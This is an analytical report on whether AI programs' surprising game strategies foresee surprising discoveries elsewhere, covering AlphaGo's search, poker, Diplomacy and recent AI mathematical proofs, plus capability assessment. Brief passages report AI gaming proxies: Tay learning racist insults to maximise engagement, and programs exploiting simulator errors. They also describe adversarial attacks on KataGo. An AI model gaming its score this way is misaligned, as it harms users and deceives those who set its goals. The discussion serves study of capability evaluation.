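# Do surprising strategies in closed games predict surprises in open-world domains?

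## The question and the three claims inside it

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have several times won games with strategies that human experts had dismissed. The best-known case is from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, has become shorthand for an idea that works and that no expert would have tried. People who think about what AI may do next often infer from that move that programs will also surprise experts in medicine, computer security or politics. Those fields differ from Go in ways that affect whether the inference holds, and the inference combines several claims,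 some of which could be true while others are false.

### Move 37

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it toward the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn early to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth, because pressing from farther out leaves the opponent more territory underneath.

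David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, was in Seoul and recalled that Go players suspected the person placing the program's stones had made an error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, pairs this recollection with a new one from Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. Lanctot recalled that his colleague Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to the room, was taken aback by the move and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. In the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a viewer of the broadcast remembered the professional commentator Michael Redmond putting the stone on his display board, then moving it elsewhere because he assumed someone had entered it wrongly.

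Retellings usually add that the move had a chance of one in ten thousand. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, explains in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. AlphaGo could estimate this because it had first learned from expert games. The figure is an example of a prior, the probability that a system gives a move or idea before trying it. It measures how far the move was from human habit, not how likely it was to work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same figure for Lee's Move 78 in game four, which helped him to his only win.

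A program with different training has a different prior. KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, learned by self-play (playing against copies or earlier versions of itself). Its main developer, David Wu, reported in *what was so great about move 37* that a recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a prior of about 25%, which makes it one of the obvious candidates for that network.

Accounts differ on how much Move 37 mattered. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, calls it decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Wu writes that, according to modern programs, the balance of the game hardly shifted around Move 37, Lee's reply was fine, and AlphaGo had other moves about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) supports Wu's account, since KataGo chose to make one other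 exchange first and then play the same move. These programs are far stronger than any commentator of 2016, so their assessment deserves more weight. Move 37 was a good move that experts would have rejected, but it probably did not win the game by itself.

### Terms

Go is a closed domain, meaning that its rules are fixed and fully known and a program can score the outcome. A business negotiation is an open domain, meaning that the possible actions, the rules for how others respond, or the measure of success is not fully known in advance. Either party may offer something nobody had considered, no set rules determine how the other will react, and the two may disagree afterwards about who did well.

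A simulator and an evaluator make closed domains convenient. A simulator is a program that computes the result of an action, so a player can try the action without taking it in the world. A Go simulator only has to place a stone and remove any captured ones. An evaluator is whatever determines how good an outcome is, such as the count of territory at the end of a Go game or a trial in patients for a new drug.

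In this report, a surprising strategy is one that competent experts would have rated unlikely or bad beforehand but that turns out to work. It has to work because, as Hassabis says in Google Arts & Culture's account, anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and a move is creative only if it is also effective. In poker, one such strategy is to bet many times the size of the pot, which is partly how the program Libratus beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. Its co-creator Noam Brown, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, says that top players had long ignored these overbets because they associated them with bad players. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

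In both games, the experts knew the option existed but misjudged its value. Redmond could see the fifth-line point, and every professional knew that a player may bet everything. Open domains allow a further kind of surprise, in which the winning action is one that nobody had thought of.

The room for surprises depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance in a domain and the best possible performance. Go gives a rough measurement. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points, and won two. Discussing the match with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse notes that professionals with the same head start lose about nine games in ten against FineArt, another strong program. The gap between the best human and the best programs therefore seems to be around two stones,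 though three games are weak evidence, and the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap play. Headroom also includes the gap between KataGo and perfect play, which is unknown.

### Existence, discovery and anticipation

"Games predict surprises elsewhere" runs together three claims:

- The existence claim: open domains contain good strategies that nobody has thought of.
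- The discovery claim: AI will find them.
- The anticipation claim: people who assess AI for dangerous abilities will fail to list these strategies beforehand.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose that two old drugs, taken together, would halt a disease that neither affects alone, and that no doctor has thought of combining them. The existence claim holds for this disease. But a stock of 2,000 drugs contains almost two million pairs, no program can simulate a patient well enough to show which ones work, and each proper trial takes years. An AI system might never find the pair, which would make the discovery claim false. Now suppose the system does find it, perhaps from a pattern in old hospital records. The anticipation claim would still be false if the people who assessed the system had written "may find new uses for existing drugs" on their list. They would have anticipated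 the result in the sense that mattered to them, without knowing which two drugs it would be.

Even in closed domains, a strategy can exist without being discovered. Go has a perfect solution, but Lantz observes that computing it may be physically impossible. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* analyses games in which a program trained specifically to beat KataGo plays poor moves from the start. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% by move 9. The attacker then set a trap that a human would easily have seen, and KataGo's position collapsed. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman without teaching it to avoid this trap. The attacker found the weakness once people had trained it to beat KataGo, so whether "AI will find it" can depend on what people set the AI to look for.

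The anticipation claim matters most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Assessors commonly work from a list of dangerous things a model might do, with a test for each. If only the existence claim holds, the list can stay close to what human attackers already know how to do. If the discovery claim also holds, a model may pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the list omits. Broad entries help, as they did in the drug case, but "may find new ways to attack computer networks" does not specify which test to run. Assessors can instead test whether the model reaches a given goal by any means. That requires a place where the model can pursue the goal harmlessly, and for some dangers no such place exists.

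An assessor who expects a Move 37 in every field may make the opposite mistake and hold back useful systems for fear of strategies that do not exist or that no program could find.

Dharna and colleagues say unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI and argue that developers should plan for it. Their evidence is 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. The anecdotes show that surprises happen in many branches of the field, but not how often, because the editors chose them for being surprising.

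### The first dispute over transfer

In the weeks before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported Hassabis's hope that the program's techniques would one day extend to climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer suggested that future programs might even answer social questions that can be expressed as games, such as international climate negotiations.

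DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced that the team would turn to general algorithms that could one day help scientists find cures for diseases, cut energy use dramatically or invent new materials. They wrote that the breakthroughs could be remarkable if AI systems proved able to discover new knowledge and strategies in those domains too.

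Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* brought the doubts together in February 2018. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that "games are a very, very unusual thing" and was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily.

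Closed games are unusual partly because their goal is easy to score. In chess, AlphaZero's score was plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss, with no other aims to balance. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and put a proper value on human life, and someone has to turn all of that into a score. Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people. Engagement was a proxy, an easily scored measure that stands in for the result actually wanted. According to Domingos, Tay learned that racist insults maximise engagement. Microsoft took the chatbot offline in less than a day.

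Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, said instead that all the famous results came from settings that people can simulate perfectly. Her own simulations included basic physics but missed the details of touch, so her robot arm still had to practice screwing on a bottle cap in the real world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, likewise saw a huge difference between a true, perfect model of an environment and one estimated from data.

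*DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (Stein, December 2018) develops this objection. AlphaZero looks ahead by computing the exact board position after each move and reply. A robot searching for an office in an unfamiliar building cannot do the same, because it does not know where the walls are. As a partial remedy, Stein and his colleagues built a robot that treated each edge of the explored area as a single possible move and learned to estimate how likely that move was to lead to the goal. In a simulated university building, it reached the goal much sooner than a robot that assumed all unseen space was empty. The method worked by making the building more like a board, and Stein admitted that it would be useless for washing dishes.

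Other doubts in the Quanta Magazine article have held up less well. Noam Brown warned that most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information, though his own poker program, Libratus, could already handle hidden cards. The article also said that AI still could not beat the video game StarCraft II, but Dharna and colleagues list DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, among the systems that later challenged top players. François Chollet of Google raised a doubt that has been harder to answer, which is that humans are not very good at games. If so, beating them at games may reveal little about fields in which they do better.

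The whole exchange was about discovery. Neither side denied that unknown cures and materials exist or asked whether anyone could list in advance what the programs would find.

The two sides also did not always discuss the same kind of transfer. Method transfer means using the same discovery procedure, such as search with a scorer, in a new domain. AlphaZero is a clear example, because one procedure, trained from scratch for each game, mastered three games. DeepMind mostly hoped for this kind of transfer, and it covers most of what Hassabis credited to AlphaGo ten years later, including programs that prove theorems and search for better algorithms. He also cites AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, named in the 2018 article as a likely next target. He described limitless clean energy and cures for diseases that scientists do not yet understand as still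 in the future, and thought they would require more general systems.

Skill transfer means that an ability a model gained by training in one domain shows up in another without new training there. IMPALA, a DeepMind system from February 2018 that learned dozens of video games together, gave an early hint of something similar. According to Quanta Magazine, time spent on one game seemed to help it with others, though it trained on all of them. Assessors need different precautions for method transfer and skill transfer. Method transfer to a dangerous domain takes deliberate work, because somebody has to build a simulator or an evaluator for that domain and run the search. Skill transfer doesn't require that work, so a model could acquire a dangerous ability while its developers were training it on something harmless.

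## How search in games finds moves that experts reject

DeepMind hoped to carry a training loop from games into science. In this loop, a program plays against itself, looks ahead to see which moves do well, adjusts its play to favor those moves, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, ran this loop on Go without learning from human games. AlphaZero ran almost the same loop on Go, chess and shogi. The details show how a program can come to play a move that experts have ruled out, and how much this depends on the game.

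### The training loop

The loop centres on a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and outputs a prior for every move and a value, which is an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. Before training, the adjustable numbers are random, so the priors and values are useless.

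A tree search corrects the network by looking ahead. Each simulation follows one line of moves and replies from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for each move along the line. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then picked its move at random, favouring moves that many simulations had gone through.

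The program chooses moves for both players in this way until the game ends, then applies the rules to find the winner. Apart from the rules, this result is the only outside information that enters the loop.

The program then retrains the network on positions from recent games. Leaving out a term that keeps the adjustable numbers small, the training reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

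Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of that result, π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's prior for that move. Training reduces the squared term by bringing v closer to z, and reduces the sum over moves by bringing p(a) closer to π(a). The retrained network then guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger, and their results become better training targets for the network.

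The search makes AlphaGo Zero play much better. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. When Silver and colleagues switched the search off and had the network play the move with the highest prior, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

*Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the skill stays within one game: a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

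### How the search chooses what to try

A search that followed only the moves with the best averages would never correct its low opinion of a good move. A search that tried every move equally would spend most of its time on bad ones. AlphaZero's compromise, which both *AlphaViT* (2024) and *MiniZero* (2023) set out, is to follow the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

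- s is the position and a is one of the legal moves in it.
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through move a.
- P(s,a) is the prior for move a.
- N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position.
- N(s,a) is the number of those simulations that went on to take move a.
- c sets how much weight the search gives to exploring. *AlphaViT* keeps it constant, while the original AlphaZero raised it slowly as a search went on.

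The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus drops each time the search tries it, and rises slowly as the search tries other moves, because N(s) grows.

The prior lets the search examine far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and still didn't lose a game in a 100-game match against it. But the prior steers the search away from moves that look bad, including some that are good.

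### When an odd move gets its first trial

Suppose that the usual move in some position has a prior of 0.4 and an odd move has a prior of 0.0001, the same as the famous figure for Move 37. Suppose also that an untried move starts with the same value, Q, as the usual one. The two moves then differ only in their bonuses, and since c and √N(s) are the same for both, those cancel. The odd move, which has had no simulations, is left with 0.0001. The usual move, after n simulations, is left with 0.4/(1 + n). The odd move comes out ahead once n reaches about 4,000, which is 0.4 divided by 0.0001.

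This answer assumes, among other things, that all the other moves look clearly worse, so nearly every simulation goes to the usual move. If all the moves looked equally good, the search would divide its simulations in proportion to the priors and would first try the odd move after about 10,000 simulations.

The starting value matters much more. With c set to 1 and values running from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, suppose an untried, odd move starts 0.1 below the usual move. The search won't try it for about a million simulations, because its tiny bonus must first grow enough to make up the difference. If instead the usual move's average has dropped 0.1 below the starting value, and the other moves also do worse than expected, the search tries the odd move within several hundred simulations. In practice, a search is most likely to try an odd move when the normal ones are turning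 out badly.

Now suppose that the odd move is first tried after 4,000 simulations and gets a value 0.1 above the usual move's average. By then the usual move's bonus has shrunk to about 0.006, so the next simulations also go to the odd move. If the opponent has a strong reply, these simulations will find it, the odd move's average will fall, and the search will return to the usual move. If the average stays high, the odd move will keep getting simulations. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations, so the odd move would need more than the usual move's 4,000 to be played, which would take a search of about 8,000 simulations in total.

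AlphaGo Zero's training searches stopped at 1,600 simulations and AlphaZero's at 800, so on these figures neither would have tried the odd move. To get around this, Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero add random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position. If the noise raises the odd move's prior from 0.0001 to 0.01, the search first tries it after about 40 simulations instead of 4,000. If the move then does well, it gets a larger share of the simulations than its original prior would have given it. Training raises the prior toward that share, so the next search of a similar position starts with a higher prior for the move.

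David Silver, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, describes this as accumulating "micro discoveries" millions of times. The same process explains how KataGo could come to give Move 37 a prior of about 25%, because after enough rounds of training, a move that once needed a deep search becomes one of the network's top candidates.

The example simplifies what happened in Seoul. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, whose first priors came from human games, also judged positions partly by quickly playing them out to the end of the game.

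### What the loop found in Go

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and found much of what people already knew. Silver and colleagues report that during training it discovered five common human joseki, the standard corner sequences that players memorise, and later settled on variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners are taught. AlphaZero likewise found the 12 most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game.

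Silver and colleagues isolated the effect of dropping human examples by training a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. Some of the moves AlphaGo Zero played must therefore have been better than the ones experts would have chosen. The rediscovered joseki and chess openings suggest, though, that experts were right about a great deal, and that a strong program plays the moves they favor more often than the famous exceptions imply.

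### The number of trials

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million in 40 days. AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Pedro Domingos told Axios, in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that AlphaGo Zero had needed vastly more games than Lee Sedol played to become a champion.

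The hardware has since become much easier to get. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. Generals.io is an online war game played on a grid, where armies grow over time and a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them. Both move at the same time, every half second.

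Straka and colleagues wrote a simulator for the game that can run 42.8 million turns a second on a single processor when the moves are random. The online game would take about eight months to play that many turns. Training runs slower because the network has to choose each move. To check the simulator, they replayed 10,000 real games in it, and it matched the real game on every cell at every turn.

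In two months on the public ladder, the program won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won by 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and by 32 to 18 against the other top-rated human. The second result comes from only 50 games, but together with the standings it leaves little doubt that the program is stronger than any human player.

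This program's network picks each move directly, without tree search. Training makes a move more likely if it led to a better result than the network had predicted. The program is scored only on whether it wins or loses, after about 730 turns in an average practice game. An earlier program from the same group had also received points during the game for progress its designers thought useful. These extra points were a proxy for winning, and without them the earlier program had settled into a reckless style that opponents could exploit. Straka and colleagues found that extra points still speed up early training, but that the advantage shrinks as training continues. Practice games were easy to run in large numbers, so the designers could drop the proxy and score only the result they wanted.

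A program that plays at random almost never captures a distant base, so at first it would have had no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore began with the bases two to six steps apart and moved them farther apart as the program improved. They could do this only because the simulator can start a game from any position.

Straka and colleagues present evidence of strong play but do not identify a strategy that experts had dismissed. Poker and Diplomacy provide better examples of surprising strategies in games with hidden information.

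### Overbets in poker

In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Noam Brown recalls that a professional facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Against such a bet, a professional with the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

Some arithmetic shows why such a bet can work. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets B dollars, sometimes with an unbeatable hand and sometimes as a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 100 + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. Calling breaks even when the proportion of bluffs is B/(100 + 2B), which is one third for a $100 bet and 49.75% for a $10,000 bet. A player who overbets can therefore bluff almost half the time, and the opponent still gains nothing by calling. This calculation ignores later rounds of betting.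 If the player bluffs too often, the opponent profits by always calling, and if the player bluffs too rarely, the opponent can safely fold every time. The overbet got its bad reputation because weak players who bet everything on a whim get this mix wrong.

Libratus found this mix through counterfactual regret minimisation rather than AlphaZero's kind of search. In this method, a program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts toward the actions that would have earned more. The method worked despite the hidden cards because the program could deal itself as many hands as it needed and count the chips after each one.

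Libratus's strategy also did not depend on secrecy. The professionals still lost even though Brown's team gave them a log of every hand Libratus had held at the end of each day's play. Players normally see only about a third of an opponent's hands.

### A naval Germany and an abandoned England

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European great power before the First World War, and all move their armies and fleets simultaneously. In the Gunboat variant, players may not talk to each other. Meta built the program Diplodocus for this variant in 2022. A related Meta program, Cicero, plays the full game with negotiation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described Diplodocus's habits to Dharna and colleagues.

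Playing as Germany, which experienced players treat as a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets early on and sent them against Scandinavia. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan left the border with France almost open. It worked very well because most of the people playing France thought a naval Germany was no threat to them and did not attack.

Playing as England, Diplodocus once gave up its entire homeland, and with it any ability to build new units, to take ground that was easier to hold. It later recovered and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra has since copied a milder form of the idea. When attacked, he now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of putting his home territory first, and he says this helped him keep pace with the program for much of one tournament.

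He still will not play the full German opening. He suspects that it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Experienced players learn to wait and see who seems friendly, because that gives steadier results. The experts' apparent mistake may therefore have been partly a difference in aims. Diplodocus trained to do well on average over many games, so an occasional disaster had little effect on its overall result. A government defending a real country cannot average its results over many attempts.

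Unlike the overbets, the naval opening depends on what opponents believe. If everyone playing France learned to attack a Germany full of fleets, the opening would presumably lose much of its value. The rules of Diplomacy don't determine what a French player will think of a German fleet, but Diplodocus had some help predicting this because its training drew heavily on human play. The evidence here is thinner than for poker, since it consists mostly of one expert's recollections.

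### What human players learned

If the programs' odd moves were better, human players who studied them should have improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game.

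To measure the quality of a move, the researchers had KataGo estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100, so a move that left the player three points worse off than KataGo's choice scored 97. To measure novelty, they found where each game's sequence of moves first differed from every previous game in the database. Games that diverged earlier counted as more novel.

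The quality of play in Go had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Games also began to depart from earlier ones sooner. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11 points, which almost closed the gap.

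Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the programs' moves by setting aside every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves improved by a similar amount. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though almost every game has reached a position new to the database by move 21.

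A comparison of play before and after 2016 cannot rule out other causes. Better evidence comes from an earlier study by Shin's group, which Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Using KataGo to measure improvement is also a problem, since players who study with programs may pick up a program's style along with its strength. KataGo's evaluation is still the best measure available, but a one-point gain on its scale need not mean one more win in every hundred games between humans.

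*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) finds a much smaller change over a longer period. Beheim analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new family of openings appeared. Japanese players had changed the opening far more in the early 1930s.

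The two results are compatible because Shin and colleagues measured how well people played the first 60 moves, while Beheim measured mainly how people began. Professionals had already found the main ways to start a game of Go, and the programs improved what came next. This is a real gain for players, but it is closer to correcting many small errors than to discovering a different way to play.

### The conditions that the loop used

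Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the problems that they hoped to tackle next as "structured". The games supplied a particular kind of structure:

- Exact rules: a program could list the legal actions and compute what followed from each one.
- Free resets: it could return to any position and try something else, as often as it liked.
- A cheap and final score: the rules settled who had won, at almost no cost, and nobody could dispute the result later.
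- Harmless failure: a lost practice game cost only some computing time.

Search in Go relied heavily on having a list of every legal move. Even a move with a prior of 0.0001 was on the list, so enough simulations or a little noise could lead the program to try it. An action missing from the list has no prior, so the program will never try it, however many simulations it runs. If the simulator's rules contain errors, the program may also learn to exploit them instead of getting better at the task.

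AlphaZero had all four conditions, and both players could see the whole board. Libratus and the Generals.io program worked without a full view, so perfect information is not necessary. Libratus also had a noisier score, since a good bet can lose to a lucky card, and it compensated by playing more hands. In Generals.io the score arrived hundreds of turns late, so the researchers started the program on short games and then had it play a great many long ones. Diplodocus departed furthest from the conditions, because its results depended on how people would react, which the rules don't specify. Data from human games provided some of that missing information.

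All of these programs trained in settings where they could start over at will and failure did no harm. Diplodocus could abandon England in training games as often as it needed to learn when doing so was worthwhile.

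## Algorithms and proofs: discovery where a program checks the answer

Mathematics has several of the features that made games easy to search. Its rules are exact, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a program can often check whether an answer is right. But mathematics has no opponent, and nobody can list the possible moves, because a proof may use an idea from any branch of the subject. AI systems started in 2022 by removing single multiplications from known algorithms. By the end of 2026 they had settled famous conjectures, some of them against the expectations of experts.

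### Searching for algorithms

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics by turning matrix multiplication into a single-player game. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly for graphics, physics and AI. The schoolbook method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the schoolbook method's 64.

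In AlphaTensor's game, the player starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the task. Each move subtracts a simple array that stands for one multiplication. The game ends when only zeros are left, so a shorter game means a faster algorithm. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor finished in 47 moves, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023, searches for computer programs instead of moves in a board game. A person writes a scorer and a crude starting program. A language model is given a few of the better programs found so far and proposes a new one, which the scorer runs. FunSearch discards programs that crash or give invalid answers, so the search can work even if the model is wrong nearly every time. It stores the best of the rest, along with enough variety to keep the search from getting stuck, and the model then varies those. After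 millions of proposals, FunSearch found a program that built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional finite geometry, with no three in a line. The previous record was 496 points.

AlphaEvolve (2025) uses stronger language models, edits whole programs instead of a single function, and can succeed with thousands of proposals. For the matrix problem, it rewrote a program that searches for multiplication methods, and the program was scored on how few multiplications it could reach. This produced a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (which include the square root of −1) in 48 multiplications. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found a version that avoids complex numbers, which set the record for ordinary numbers at 48 as well. A method from 1970 needs only 46, but it fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be reused on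 larger matrices.

Most of the saving comes from the reuse. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be split into 4×4 blocks five times, so Strassen's method takes 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications and the new one takes 48⁵, or about 255 million. For very large n×n matrices, people measure progress by the exponent of n in the number of steps, which is about 2.807 with 49 multiplications and 2.793 with 48. More elaborate human methods had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, that an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25+ε in October 2026, where ε can be any positive number, however small.

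DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It improved on the best known answer in about a fifth of them and only matched it in about three quarters. The 48-multiplication method was a weaker kind of surprise than Move 37 because experts hadn't dismissed the idea. They had looked for improvements on 49 and not found one.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs if the unit is the grid spacing, but some longer distances occur more often. A point well inside a grid with spacing 1 has 4 neighbours at distance 1 and 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 16 at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those into unit distances. Bigger grids contain distances with still more neighbours, but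 the number of neighbours rises very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

Most experts thought Erdős's unit distance conjecture was true, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), in which nine mathematicians explain and discuss the result. Noga Alon believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

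On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had done so. OpenAI had been testing the model, a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

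The advantage appears only when n, the number of points, is extremely large. Each point in Erdős's grid has roughly n^(0.69/ln ln n) neighbours at the best distance, and that exponent stays above the new theorem's 0.014 until n has more than 10²¹ digits. For any number of points that somebody could draw, the grid beats what the new theorem guarantees. The conjecture is still false, because it was about what happens as n grows without limit.

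The construction generalises the grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many richer such systems, called number fields, and rank them by degree, a measure of their complexity. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to fix one number field and take more and more points from it. Every field then gives the same bound Erdős found, so there is no reason to expect a different field to help. The model instead kept the size of the numbers within a fixed limit and moved to fields of higher and higher degree. Number theorists already had the theorems showing that suitable fields exist.

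Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had come close when he briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

People checked this proof. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to review it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The nine mathematicians then wrote a simpler version, a few pages long.

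### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Five months later, AI models refuted an assumption on which computer scientists had built many other results. The input to the 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each involving three yes-or-no variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices for n variables takes 2^n steps. The best earlier algorithms took roughly 1.31^n, far fewer but still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

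In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch published a draft he had written about two years earlier. He described ETH as widely believed, along with two other assumptions: that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. The main reason he gave was that many people had tried to do better and failed, which he noted was not mathematical evidence.

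All three assumptions were disproved within a month. Anthropic improved the running times for the second and third to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. If nothing else about the algorithms differed, the n^1.9992 algorithm would save about 1% of the running time on a list of a million numbers. An OpenAI model proved a fourth assumption that Gasarch favoured, the unique games conjecture. He counted himself right on one of the four.

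OpenAI announced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026, and Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 raised to the power C · n · log log n / √(log n) steps, for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive constant c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words, in the process.

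Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, agreed to help study the result.

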